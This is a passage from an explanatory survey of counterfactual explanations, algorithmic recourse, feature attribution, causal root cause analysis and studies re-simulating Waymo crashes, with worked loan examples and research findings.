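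Karimi and colleagues also distinguish features that can change from features a person can change directly. Unlike race, a credit score can change, but only through things like income and debt, so "raise your credit score" is not an action. Some actions add to a process without replacing it. For example, money from the applicant's family would increase her savings, and she could keep saving from her salary.

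Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models. They thought companies would find it extremely hard to build accurate ones and explain them to the public, and they wanted people to be able to check their data for mistakes. If the bank recorded the applicant's savings wrongly, she needs to know what the decision would have been with the correct figure and everything else unchanged, so it is right to use the simple calculation, which changes only that figure.

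Nobody knows the equations for sure, which remains a problem for giving advice. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) takes them as unknown and treats the problem probabilistically. Some methods need only a causal diagram, but they rely on average effects among similar people. In our example, the average saver needs an income of 47.5, but an applicant who would save only a quarter of her raise needs 50, so advice based on the average would leave her short.

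*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) lists further assumptions. One is that the model is monotonic, so that increasing a favourable factor, such as income, never hurts an applicant's chances. Another is that advice about one decision can ignore the rest of a person's life. A new job might raise our applicant's income enough for the loan but make it harder for her to rent a flat, if landlords want to see two years with the same employer.

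### Approval without improvement

Suppose the applicant borrows $7,500 from her sister, puts it in her savings account for a week and applies again. She scores 75 and gets the loan, but she is no better able to repay it because she owes the $7,500 to her sister.

*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes acceptance, where the model's decision gets better, from improvement, where the outcome it is meant to predict gets better. In one example, a hospital uses a model to keep out visitors who probably have Covid. Taking cough drops might get an infected visitor through the door, but it wouldn't make them less infectious. Causal recourse can still recommend such an action, because it considers how actions affect the model's decision, but not how they affect the outcome.

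Their alternative is to recommend the cheapest action that makes the good outcome itself likely enough, for example one that gives the applicant a 95% chance of being able to repay. If the bank's predictions stay accurate for people who have followed its advice, improvement also brings approval. Let γ be the chance of the good outcome, t the predicted chance above which the bank approves, and η the chance of approval. The bank's average prediction must equal γ. It can be at most 1 for people it approves and at most t for people it refuses, so γ ≤ η + t(1 − η), which gives

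η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t).

With γ at 0.95 and t at 0.5, the chance of approval is at least 90%.

The researchers compared the methods on four fully or partly artificial datasets, with 200 people in each of ten runs. Where people could game the model with little effort, nearest-input explanations and ordinary causal recourse led to almost no improvement. In a hiring example, both advised applicants only to polish their profiles on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The new method advised them to get a degree or more experience, which took more effort but made them better programmers. These tests assumed correct causal knowledge, which real employers seldom have.

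König and colleagues accept that gaming a model may be justified when the model does something morally questionable. They also think that someone who wants to contest a decision needs other explanations, including ones that nobody could act on, such as "your predicted risk would have been lower if you came from another country".

### When the bank retrains its model

The nearest approved input lies at the edge of approval, so it has no margin for error. If the applicant raises her savings to 17.5 and the bank has meanwhile moved its cut-off from 75 to 76, it will refuse her again. It would also refuse her, even at the old cut-off, if she had saved only 17.4. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) treats these as separate problems, changes to the model and imperfect execution.

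Researchers have proposed many methods for producing explanations that remain valid after retraining, but have usually tested each against the kind of change it was designed for. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) tested six of these methods and two simpler ones against the same eight kinds of change, using four datasets with 1,000 altered models for each. Some alterations shifted a model's parameters slightly at random, while others retrained the model on resampled data, or on the same data from a new random starting point.

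On a breast cancer dataset, explanations from the method of Wachter and colleagues remained valid for 96% of models with small parameter shifts, but for only 50% of models retrained from a new starting point. For a method whose formal guarantee covers small shifts but not retraining, validity fell from 94% to 11%. Small parameter shifts changed under 1% of a model's predictions on average, while retraining changed 4.6%. Both shares are small, but nearest-input explanations lie where predictions are most likely to change.

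The most reliable method, RobX, looks for inputs surrounded by other inputs that the model also approves. Its explanations survived retraining at least 99.4% of the time in every test, but they require bigger changes from the applicant. On a set of home-equity credit data, a stricter setting raised the average distance between the original and suggested inputs from 0.96 to 1.37 without making the explanations noticeably more robust. An applicant told to save $25,000, when $17,500 would probably have been enough, may reasonably object to saving more because the bank retrains its model.

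Kostrzewa and Zięba altered the models at random or through changes to the training data, but models can also change because people follow the advice. If a bank tells thousands of people to raise their savings and many of them borrow the money for a week, savings will stop predicting repayment. The retrained model will then give less weight to savings and refuse the next people who follow the advice.

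*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) studies this effect. In a model of college admissions fitted to real data, the acceptance rate of people who had followed nearest-input or ordinary causal advice dropped by nearly 80% after retraining. The researchers had made gaming easier than real improvement to bring out the difference between methods, so this isn't an estimate for actual colleges. In all their tests, the acceptance rate didn't drop for people who had followed advice aimed at improvement.

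They also show with an example that honest advice can fail. Half of all applicants for a programming job have a degree, and each applicant has a hidden level of autonomy, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Applicants with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and those without one if it is above 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but people without one are active only if they are qualified.

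The company can't see autonomy, so it accepts everyone with a degree, 55% of whom are qualified, and rejects people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity. Suppose all the rejected applicants get degrees and become active on GitHub as a result. Only about 18% of them, those with autonomy between 0.45 and 0.55, are now qualified. The company can't tell these new graduates apart from earlier ones. Once they supply 20% of the training data, the share of qualified people among all graduates falls to about 43%, and the retrained model rejects every graduate. This happens even though nobody gamed the model and some of the new graduates had become qualified.

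One response is for the bank to plan for people's reactions when it trains the model. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* that repeated retraining can settle on a model that stays the same after people respond to it, as long as they don't respond too strongly. They also report that, on credit data, models trained to allow for the causal effects of people's actions rewarded gaming less. The proof assumes a linear scoring formula, known causal effects and costs that rise with the square of the change, so a real lender could use it as a guide but not a guarantee.

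### Choosing which explanation to give

A refused applicant usually sees only one explanation, chosen by someone else. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) compares the explanations that ten algorithms gave for one person in an Australian credit dataset. The explanations varied widely, and a bank could have brought any feature into the explanation by switching between algorithms. Even a single method can produce many explanations for the same person, according to *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022).

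That variety is helpful when the bank wants to help and offers several options. It is a problem when the bank has something to hide. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, define an explanation as cherry-picked if it isn't the top-ranked one under the rule that the provider is supposed to follow. In one of their examples, a bank refuses a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. Two of the changes that would have got her approved are:

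| Change | Features changed | Scaled straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income of €28,000, and male | 2 | 1.044 |
| Income of €26,000, a permanent job, and a year older | 3 | 1.025 |

If the bank's rule is to change as few features as possible, it should give her the first explanation, which reveals that the model uses gender. But the bank can look at both explanations, give her the second, and say afterwards that its rule was to minimise distance. Both rules are reasonable, so an auditor who learns the rule only from the bank can't tell that the bank chose it after seeing the explanations.

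Hinns and colleagues considered auditors with access to the whole procedure, to part of it, or only to the explanations. Cherry-picking was difficult to detect even with full access. In their experiments, the ordinary variation between explanations was often larger than the effect of cherry-picking on measures such as distance and sparsity. They recommend standard, reproducible procedures over attempts to catch cheating afterwards. A regulator could make banks register their distance measure and a rule for breaking ties before applications come in, though it would still have to check that the banks followed them.

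An auditor with access to the model can test the effect of a feature like gender by changing the entry on every application and counting how many decisions change. A few explanations that don't mention gender can't replace this test. Wachter and colleagues warn that an explanation can show that a protected feature mattered, but its absence from an explanation doesn't show that it was irrelevant. In the law school example, the same model produced explanations that included changing race to white for both Black students but didn't mention race for the three white students.

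### Mistaking the model for the world

Even a truthful explanation can mislead people about what causes what. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions*, asked 93 people to advise a friend called Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group heard nothing about AI. A second learned that an AI system had predicted Tom earned less than £30,000. A third also received counterfactual explanations, for example that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

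The participants considered nine features. Some, such as an advanced degree, plausibly raise pay. Others, such as expensive haircuts, are more likely to result from high pay, and an office plant is probably unrelated to pay. For each feature, participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they expected people with it to earn more, and whether they would recommend it to Tom for raising his salary.

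People who had seen the explanations gave significantly stronger recommendations than either of the other groups (p < 0.001 for both comparisons). Their expectations about who earns more did not differ significantly from those of people who had seen only the prediction (p = 0.36). This suggests that the explanations affected what people thought would raise Tom's pay, not just what they thought went along with high pay. The explanations had no significant effect for a degree or for the choice between the public and private sectors, which people already thought worth recommending.

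The overall effect was fairly small, so Tešić and Hahn repeated the experiment with 271 people and found the effect again. They also told half the participants, in a note, that AI systems learn correlations and that a correlated factor doesn't necessarily cause higher pay. Among people who saw explanations, the note significantly weakened the recommendations (p = 0.01), to about the level of those who had seen only the prediction. A bank could add such a note at almost no cost.

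The experiments measured causal beliefs indirectly, through advice about a fictional friend, Tom. Participants were also asked to assume that Tom had the money and time to follow the advice, so recommending an office plant may have seemed harmless even to people who doubted that it would work. Still, the mistake is easy to make because the same explanation can be useful in some settings but not others. A loan applicant wants the model's decision to change, so a fact about the model is useful to them. Tom's salary doesn't depend on the system's prediction, so he would gain nothing by changing it.

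### Adding up explanations across a group

Shmueli and colleagues note that researchers can also combine explanations across many cases to learn about a model. For example, they can average the cost of recourse in different groups. If refused applicants from one ethnic group need on average $12,000 more income and others need $8,000 more, the first group is further from approval. This difference matters even if both groups are refused at the same rate.

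However, the average shortfall covers only people the bank refused, which can make it misleading. Suppose the bank refuses 20 of a group's 100 applicants, and they fall 15 points short of the cut-off on average. It then raises the cut-off for this group alone by 2 points. The original 20 now fall 17 points short on average, and the bank refuses another 20 people who fall 1 point short on average. The average shortfall drops from 15 points to 9. By this measure the group seems better off, although the bank has doubled its refusals.

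Ignoring causes when calculating the change an applicant needs can also hide a difference between groups. Two applicants who are both 15 points short need the same extra income if we change only the income entry. But if one would save half of a raise and the other only a quarter, because rents are higher where she lives, the first needs a raise of $7,500 and the second $10,000. The model scores both by the same rule, and the difference comes from the housing market.

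Another common-sense summary is to count how often each feature appears in the explanations. With the bank's formula, a dollar of savings adds twice as many points as a dollar of income. If distance is the sum of changes in dollars, every refused applicant's nearest approval involves a change in savings alone, so savings appears in 100% of explanations. The count would be the same even if the refusal rates of two groups differed entirely because of their incomes.

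These summaries describe the model's rules and where refused applicants stand relative to them, but not what causes a gap in refusal rates. Even Wachter and colleagues, strong advocates of counterfactual explanations, expect large-scale statistical analysis to be better at finding systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions.

### What the law requires

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, contained no binding right to have a particular decision explained. The EU's Court of Justice took a broader view in its *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment of February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that people in this position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used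 to turn their data into the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so handing over a complicated formula isn't enough.

The court suggested that telling people how far different personal data would have led to a different result could be enough. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the court didn't settle which of the many possible changes a company should report, or require the company to recommend a way to get approved. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

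Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the people affected consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and it applies to most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring. Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the chapter that sets requirements for high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter but relies on that chapter's definition of a high-risk system.

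## Outcomes with several causes

Suppose a bank refuses anyone who owes more than $8,000 on credit cards or has missed a payment in the past year. One applicant owes $9,000 and missed a payment in March. Either problem was enough for a refusal, which philosophers call overdetermination, so removing only one would not have changed the decision. Testing one change at a time would therefore suggest that neither problem mattered, although the bank had no other reason to refuse her.

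Several answers to her "why?" are correct, and they are useful for different things.

| Question | Answer | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Would fixing one problem have changed the decision? | No | Warning her that paying off the debt won't be enough |
| What is the smallest change that would have? | Fixing both | Telling her what to do before she reapplies |
| Which problem was enough on its own? | Either | Predicting whom else the bank will refuse |
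| How much did each contribute? | Half | Dividing one refusal between its causes |

The halves are Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors can be added. If we start with an applicant who has neither problem, whichever problem we add first turns approval into refusal, and adding the other changes nothing. Each problem comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets half.

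Now suppose the bank refused only people with both problems. The problem we add last would then make the difference, and each would again get half. Under this rule she could get the loan by fixing either problem, but under the original rule she has to fix both. If she sees only the two halves, she can't tell which rule the bank uses.

### Actual causes and degrees of responsibility

It would be strange to conclude that nothing caused the refusal. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of an actual cause, an event that caused a particular outcome in a particular case, avoids this. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, restate the definition for a model's inputs as three conditions:

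1. The input really had the value in question, and the model really gave the output.
2. We can set some of the other inputs, if necessary to values they didn't have, so that the output occurs with the actual value of this input but not with some other value.
3. The cause contains nothing superfluous, so no part of it meets the first two conditions alone.

To test whether the applicant's debt caused the refusal, we imagine that she had never missed a payment. The bank would then have refused her with $9,000 of debt and approved her with $7,000, so the debt is an actual cause. By the same reasoning, the missed payment is also an actual cause. Neither is a but-for cause, because changing only one of them would not have changed the bank's decision.

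The second condition is permissive because it lets us imagine a different applicant. Halpern later proposed a version in which we may hold other factors fixed only at their actual values. In that version, the debt and the missed payment together are one cause, and each is only part of it.

Causes can also differ in how much they mattered. To find a factor's degree of responsibility, we look for the smallest set of factors that includes it and would have changed the outcome if removed. Every factor in the set must be needed for that change. The degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the set. The debt and the missed payment each get 1/2. If there were a third disqualifying problem, each of the three would get 1/3.

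An example adapted from Mothilal and colleagues shows how this differs from a Shapley value. A bank refuses anyone with 5 or more risk points, and an applicant has 6.

| Factor | Points | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card debt | 4 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Missed payment | 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Recent move | 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

Removing the debt alone would get her approved. Removing the missed payment alone would leave 5 points, so approval would also require removing the move. The Shapley values add up to 1 because they divide a single refusal, but the degrees of responsibility add up to 2, so we shouldn't read them as shares.

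### Reproducing a crash and avoiding it

Engineers sometimes want to reproduce a failure to study it, and sometimes want to prevent it. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues argue in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) that these aims need different explanations. They study a simulated car that a neural network steers along a track with obstacles. After a crash, they remove some obstacles and rerun the simulation to see whether the car still hits the same one.

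A sufficient explanation is a set of obstacles that reproduces the crash on an otherwise empty track. A necessary explanation is a set whose removal from the original scene prevents the crash. Neither set may include an obstacle that could be left out without changing the result.

In their example, the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, and so are obstacles 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 doesn't prevent it, because obstacle 1 is still there. Removing 1 and 3 together does, so these two form a necessary explanation, and each has a responsibility of 1/2. But placing only those two on an empty track would not reproduce the crash. Removing obstacle 6 would also prevent the crash, but only trivially, because the car can't hit an obstacle that isn't there. The researchers therefore didn't allow the removal of whatever the car had hit in their experiments.

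Both names are slightly stronger than their definitions. Removing obstacles 1 and 3 prevents this crash, but the car might hit something else instead. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are sufficient only on an otherwise empty track. With more obstacles, the car might take a different path and miss obstacle 6, so engineers who want new versions of the crash still have to run each one.

Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, shows how a hidden condition of this kind could keep someone from getting a loan. A bank approves people whose income plus five times their savings is above 225,000. Savings equal 30% of income plus an initial deposit. An income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 are sufficient, since they produce savings of 40,000. But an applicant told only this might think she can spend 20,000 of her savings, and the bank would then refuse her. Beckers therefore proposes that a sufficient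 explanation should also list what people must not change.

A scene with 19 obstacles has more than 500,000 possible sets to remove, too many to simulate. Yaacov and colleagues use responsibility to decide what to try:

1. Run 50 simulations, removing a random set of obstacles in each.
2. Keep the sets that prevented the crash, except those that contain a smaller set that also did.
3. Estimate each obstacle's responsibility from the smallest remaining set that includes it.
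4. Remove obstacles from the original scene, starting with the most responsible, until the crash no longer happens.
5. Look for a smaller set among the removed obstacles that also prevents it.

Poor estimates slow the search but don't make its answer wrong, as long as removing every movable obstacle would prevent the crash. The researchers compared their method with trying every set in order of size, using two driving simulators and scenes with 15 to 19 obstacles. Their method needed about 5% to 78% fewer simulations, depending on the track.

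They then tested whether the explanations help in finding a similar scene without the crash. For each crash, they ran 400 simulations, using a third to find necessary explanations and the rest to try moving only the obstacles in those explanations. They compared this with random changes to the scene and with DeCaF, an existing method that learns from earlier simulations which scenes are likely to be safe.

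In the simpler simulator, random changes worked every time, so the new method couldn't improve on their success rate, but it found solutions closer to the original scene. On one narrow track with 19 obstacles, its average distance from the original was 0.42, compared with 0.67 for DeCaF and 1.03 for random changes. In the more realistic simulator, no method succeeded every time, but the new one had the highest success rate on every track.

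### Shapley values for a model's inputs

A feature attribution gives each input a score for its contribution to a model's output. One popular program, LIME, tries many slightly altered inputs and fits a simple linear formula to the results. Another, SHAP, uses Shapley values. The Shapley value of input *i*, out of *n* inputs, is

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

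where S runs over every set of the other inputs, including the empty set. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before *i*. The second is the change in the output from adding *i*, where v(S) is the output we expect when only the inputs in S have their actual values.

The other inputs also need values, and the scores depend on how we choose them. Lee and colleagues distinguish three versions of the Shapley value, one for each level of Pearl's hierarchy.

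The association version averages the output over cases that share the values in S. Suppose shark attacks and ice cream sales both rise in warm months, half of all months are warm, and a shop's profit is high whenever its ice cream sales are high. In a warm month, shark attacks and sales each get a score of 1/4 for the high profit, because months with many shark attacks tend to be profitable.

The intervention version sets the values in S instead. Setting shark attacks to a high number doesn't change profits, so shark attacks get a score of zero. But this version averages over the whole population, so its scores can be wrong for one person. Lee and colleagues give the example of Alice, who had a flu shot and still caught flu. In their made-up population, 10% of people get the shot. The shot would protect 90% of people, 9% would never catch flu anyway, and 1% would catch it with or without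 the shot. The intervention version gives Alice's shot a score of −0.81, as if it had done a lot to prevent her from catching flu. But since she caught flu despite the shot, she must be in the 1%, and the shot made no difference to her.

The counterfactual version, which Lee and colleagues introduce, starts from what happened and gives her shot a score of zero. For a set of factors Z, it calculates

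E[Y<sub>Z(u)</sub>(u) − Y<sub>Z(u′)</sub>(u)],

where u is a unit that fits everything we observed and u′ is a unit drawn at random from the whole population. In other words, we keep the case as it was but give the factors in Z the values they had in a random other case. The formula for Shapley values then divides the effect of all the factors among them.

Lee and colleagues call these random alternatives a natural baseline. This baseline gives more credit to unusual causes, as people tend to do. If a forest fire needs both lightning and oxygen, and lightning is present 1% of the time and oxygen 99%, then lightning gets a score of about 0.985 and oxygen 0.005. With a single yes-or-no cause that was present, the score is the probability of necessity multiplied by the fraction of the time the cause is absent.

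Suppose 40% of the bank's applicants have too much debt and 10% have missed a payment, and that the two problems are unrelated. The applicant with both problems would get these scores:

| Bank's rule | Debt | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse if either problem is present | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Refuse only if both are present | 0.33 | 0.63 |

These scores depend on the rule, unlike the earlier scores of one half each. If refusal requires both problems, the missed payment gets the higher score because it is rarer. If either problem is enough, the two scores are still equal, and they add up to 0.54, the difference between her refusal (counted as 1) and the 46% refusal rate for all applicants.

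Lee and colleagues tested the three versions on images of digits in which certain colours usually go with certain digits. They trained one classifier on the coloured images and another on greyscale copies. The association scores were the same for both classifiers, although only one could use colour. The intervention scores differed between the classifiers, but colour had a nonzero score even for images of the digit 0, which were white and had no hue to change. The counterfactual score for colour was zero for the greyscale classifier. For the colour classifier on images of the digit 0, it was a range that included zero.

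The researchers also trained two classifiers to detect open mouths in photos of celebrities, one of them on data adjusted so that smiling was no longer a clue. For a photo of a smiling man with his mouth closed, the association and intervention versions gave the smile a positive score with both classifiers, while the counterfactual version gave it a positive score only with the classifier trained on unadjusted data. The counterfactual version's scores also differed significantly between the classifiers across a sample of 80 photos.

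In both tests, the researchers judged the scores against what they expected from how they had built the classifiers. That standard is reasonable for an artificial test, but someone explaining a real decision rarely has one. Lee and colleagues also prove that, for yes-or-no variables, observational data alone provide no information about the counterfactual scores. Analysts need experiments or assumptions, and even then the range of possible scores may be wide.

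A score of zero can also be misleading. Suppose one more unit of some factor lowers the outcome by 1 directly but raises it by 2 through a second factor, for a total effect of +1. The Shapley formula averages the direct effect of −1 and the total effect of +1, so the factor scores zero. Lee and colleagues suggest reporting both the average contribution and how much it varies, which would reveal the cancellation.

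### When scores and counterfactuals disagree

An input can contribute a lot to a score without affecting the decision. Under the earlier formula, income plus twice savings with a cut-off of 75, an applicant with an income of 60 and savings of 20 scores 100. If the average income is 45, her income gets a large attribution of +15, but with an average income she would have scored 85 and still been approved. In 2020, Carlos Fernández-Loría, Foster Provost and Xintian Han made this argument against using importance scores to explain decisions. They preferred to explain a decision with a set of inputs that would change it if all of them changed, but not if only some did. This is the same idea as a necessary explanation for a crash.

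Mothilal and colleagues measured how often the two approaches disagree. They applied LIME, SHAP and two counterfactual explanation methods to models trained on three income and credit datasets. To test whether an important feature was necessary, they let only that feature change and counted how often the decision could change. To test whether it was sufficient, they fixed it and let all the other features change.

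On the German credit data, which has 20 features, changing just one of the three features that LIME or SHAP ranked highest changed the decision less than half the time, and often less than 30% of the time. Changing the other 17 features changed it almost every time. This comparison is a little unfair because it sets one feature against 17, but changing all of the top three together also often failed to change the decision. Holding a top feature constant hardly ever prevented a different decision, so most of these features were neither necessary nor sufficient.

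The rankings also differed. On the same data, the two features that changed most often in one method's counterfactuals ranked 13th and 18th in LIME. The methods agreed much more closely on data from LendingClub, where a single feature, the lender's own grade for each loan, dominated the decisions. With a hospital model that used more than 200 features, a counterfactual method highlighted triage information, LIME highlighted the patient's main complaint, and SHAP highlighted demographic features. Analysts who each used only one of these methods might draw quite different conclusions about the model.

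A feature that appears in many counterfactuals offers an easy way to change the decision, while a high attribution means the feature moved the output far from some baseline. Disagreements between the methods therefore don't prove that any of them is faulty. However, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves that attributions can be uninformative about questions people often use them to answer.

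Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, and linear if its scores for the sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up a model's sensitivity to each input on the way from the baseline to the actual input. For flexible models such as neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves.

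Suppose a model scores applicants on savings alone. An applicant with savings of 10 thousand scores 50, and the baseline is someone with 20 thousand, who scores 60. Any complete method must give her savings an attribution of −10. In one model, the score rises steadily between the two points, so savings of 12 thousand would give her 52. In another, the score first falls by a point for each extra thousand and rises steeply later, so the same savings would give her 48. The attribution is the same in both models, so she can't learn from it whether saving a little more would help. She could find out by running the model with savings of 12 thousand. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise conclude that running the model repeatedly can work better than complicated attribution methods once someone has a definite question.

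*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) interprets the theorem as showing that choosing a method means choosing which formal properties to keep. That helps researchers compare methods, but it doesn't show the applicant what would happen if she saved more. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025) argues that SHAP becomes safe to use if we replace v(S) with a better function. This addresses cases where SHAP misleads people about which features matter most, but even a correct ranking wouldn't show whether to raise or lower a feature.

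Fokkema and colleagues (2023) prove that no attribution method can always point people to a change that works and also give similar explanations to similar people. For example, one applicant may be slightly closer to approval by raising their income, and a nearly identical applicant by raising their savings, so useful advice has to change abruptly somewhere between them. The result also covers counterfactual explanations. One way around it is to give each person several options.

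*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) deals with correlated features, such as income and savings. Two equally accurate models may rely on different features, so an importance ranking that is faithful to one model may be wrong for the other. If the bank retrained its model, the most important feature could change with no loss of accuracy.

### Tracing one anomaly to its source

When one request to a website takes unusually long, several of the services behind it are often slow at once, and the trouble may not have started at the service with the most unusual reading. *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* (Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which Y = X + N, where X and N each average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose X is 2 and N is 1. Then Y is 3, which is about 2.1 of its own standard deviations above average, compared with 2 for X, so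 Y is more unusual. But an N of 1 or more occurs about 16% of the time, so nothing surprising happened at Y itself, and X is the better explanation for Y's high value.

Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues (2022), in *Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers*, develop this into a method for explaining a single event. It requires a causal diagram and an equation for each variable. The method first scores how extreme the event was:

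S = −log P(an outcome at least this extreme).

The method then works out the background noise of every variable in this event, which is the abduction step of any counterfactual. It replaces the noise of one variable after another with ordinary random values and recalculates how likely such an extreme outcome would be. A variable contributes a lot if ordinary noise in that variable would have made the outcome much less likely. The contributions depend on the order of replacement, so the method uses Shapley values, which add up to S.

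In a hypothetical online shop, a web service depends on services for shipping, buying and data. One customer's request is extremely slow. The method attributes 58% of the anomaly to the web service itself, 40% to the database and 1% each to shipping and buying. Those two are also slow, but mostly because of the services they rely on.

Such percentages are easy to misread. Suppose an outage happens only when a traffic surge and a disk failure occur on the same day. Surges occur on one day in 10 and disk failures, independently, on one day in 1,000. S is −log(1/10,000), or about 9.2, of which the surge contributes 2.3 and the disk failure 6.9. The surge therefore gets only 25%, although the outage wouldn't have happened without it. If instead either event were enough to cause an outage and both happened on the same day, each would get 50%, even though disk failures are a hundred times rarer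 than surges.

The researchers tested the method on 1,000 random causal systems with one to five planted faults per event. It ranked the true causes higher than a simple method that sorted variables by how unusual their values were. When the researchers deleted 10% to 40% of the arrows from the causal diagram, the rankings got worse but stayed at least as good as the simple method's. However, the systems' true equations were linear, as the method assumed, so real systems could be harder. Budhathoki and colleagues warn that there is no reason to expect sensible results if the method assumes the wrong type of equation.

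They also applied it to four days of extreme flow just below where three English rivers meet. The method attributed the peaks almost entirely to high flows upstream. This result is reassuring, but the test was not demanding, because the flow there is roughly the sum of the flows of the three rivers.

Okati, Garrido Mejia and colleagues (2024), two of whom helped invent the method, describe practical problems with it in *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge*. Few engineers have a complete causal diagram with equations. Even if they do, the method has to apply the equations under rare conditions, where there are few data to check them against. The method also relies on Shapley values, which Budhathoki and colleagues say are infeasible to compute exactly for more than some tens of variables.

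With less information, one can use the outlier scores themselves. If one variable has a score of at least *c*, the chance that another has a score of at least *c* + 3 is no more than e<sup>−3</sup>, or about 5%. A mild anomaly is therefore unlikely to have caused a much stronger one. The published version of the same paper (Orchard, Okati and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning to chains of causes. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (Schkoda and Janzing, 2026) shows how to produce a shortlist of possible root causes when the causal diagram is unknown, provided the disturbance is strong and spreads through the system by its usual linear equations.

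All these methods explain why one event differed from normal, so they attribute little or nothing to a problem that is always present. If the shop's database adds two seconds to every request, that delay is part of normal behaviour and contributes nothing to the score of an unusually slow request. Over a year, it may still account for most of the time customers spend waiting.

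## Robotaxi crashes one at a time and as a rate

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, defends its safety record in two ways. Its researchers re-simulate single crashes with a different driver at the wheel, which can suggest whether that driver would have avoided the crash. They also compare Waymo's crashes per mile with those of human drivers, which can show whether the fleet crashes less often, but not whether someone else would have avoided a particular crash.

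### Replacing one driver

Researchers who re-simulate a crash follow the usual three steps for a counterfactual. They work out each vehicle's position and speed from the evidence (abduction), replace one of the drivers (action), and run the simulation to see whether the vehicles still collide (prediction).

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, did this with fatal crashes between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo later began offering rides. They reconstructed 72 crashes and put Waymo's software in place of one human driver at a time, for 91 drivers in total. Of these, 52 were initiators, who had made the unexpected move that led to the crash, and 39 were responders, who had to react to it.

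When the software replaced the initiator, no simulation ended in a collision. This was the easier test, because if the original driver ran a red light, almost any driver who stopped at it would have prevented the crash. When the software replaced the responder, it avoided 82% of the collisions and made another 10% less severe. In the remaining 8%, another vehicle hit the car from behind, as in the original crash.

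The study included only crashes that human drivers had failed to avoid, so the researchers couldn't count trips that a human finished safely but on which the software would have crashed. The results therefore don't show the net effect of replacing human drivers. The researchers also warn about simulating single crashes from police reports alone, because several speeds may fit the same report and the outcome can depend on which one they choose.

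Doing better than a driver who crashed is also a low standard, since some of those drivers will have been drunk, tired or looking elsewhere. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) compared the software with a simulated human who is sober and always watching the danger. They call this model NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict", and acknowledge that no real driver is so consistent.

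They ran both drivers through 16 conflicts based on Chandler's fatal crashes, always as the responder. Waymo's software avoided 12 collisions and the modelled human avoided 10. The human didn't do better in any of the 16, so the results must divide up like this:

| | Modelled human avoids collision | Modelled human crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's software avoids collision | 10 | 2 |
| Waymo's software crashes | 0 | 4 |

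The software avoided only two more collisions than the modelled human. It was also somewhat better at making collisions less severe. Overall, it cut the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for the modelled human.

An important limitation of NIEON, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the modelled human enters each conflict at the speed and position that Waymo's software had already chosen. The comparison therefore tests how well a driver gets out of danger, but not whether a careful driver would have avoided the situation altogether.

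### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives the preliminary facts in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The car had just dropped off a passenger outside the school and turned left onto 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth and ran across the road in front of that vehicle, from behind a large SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph, and it braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

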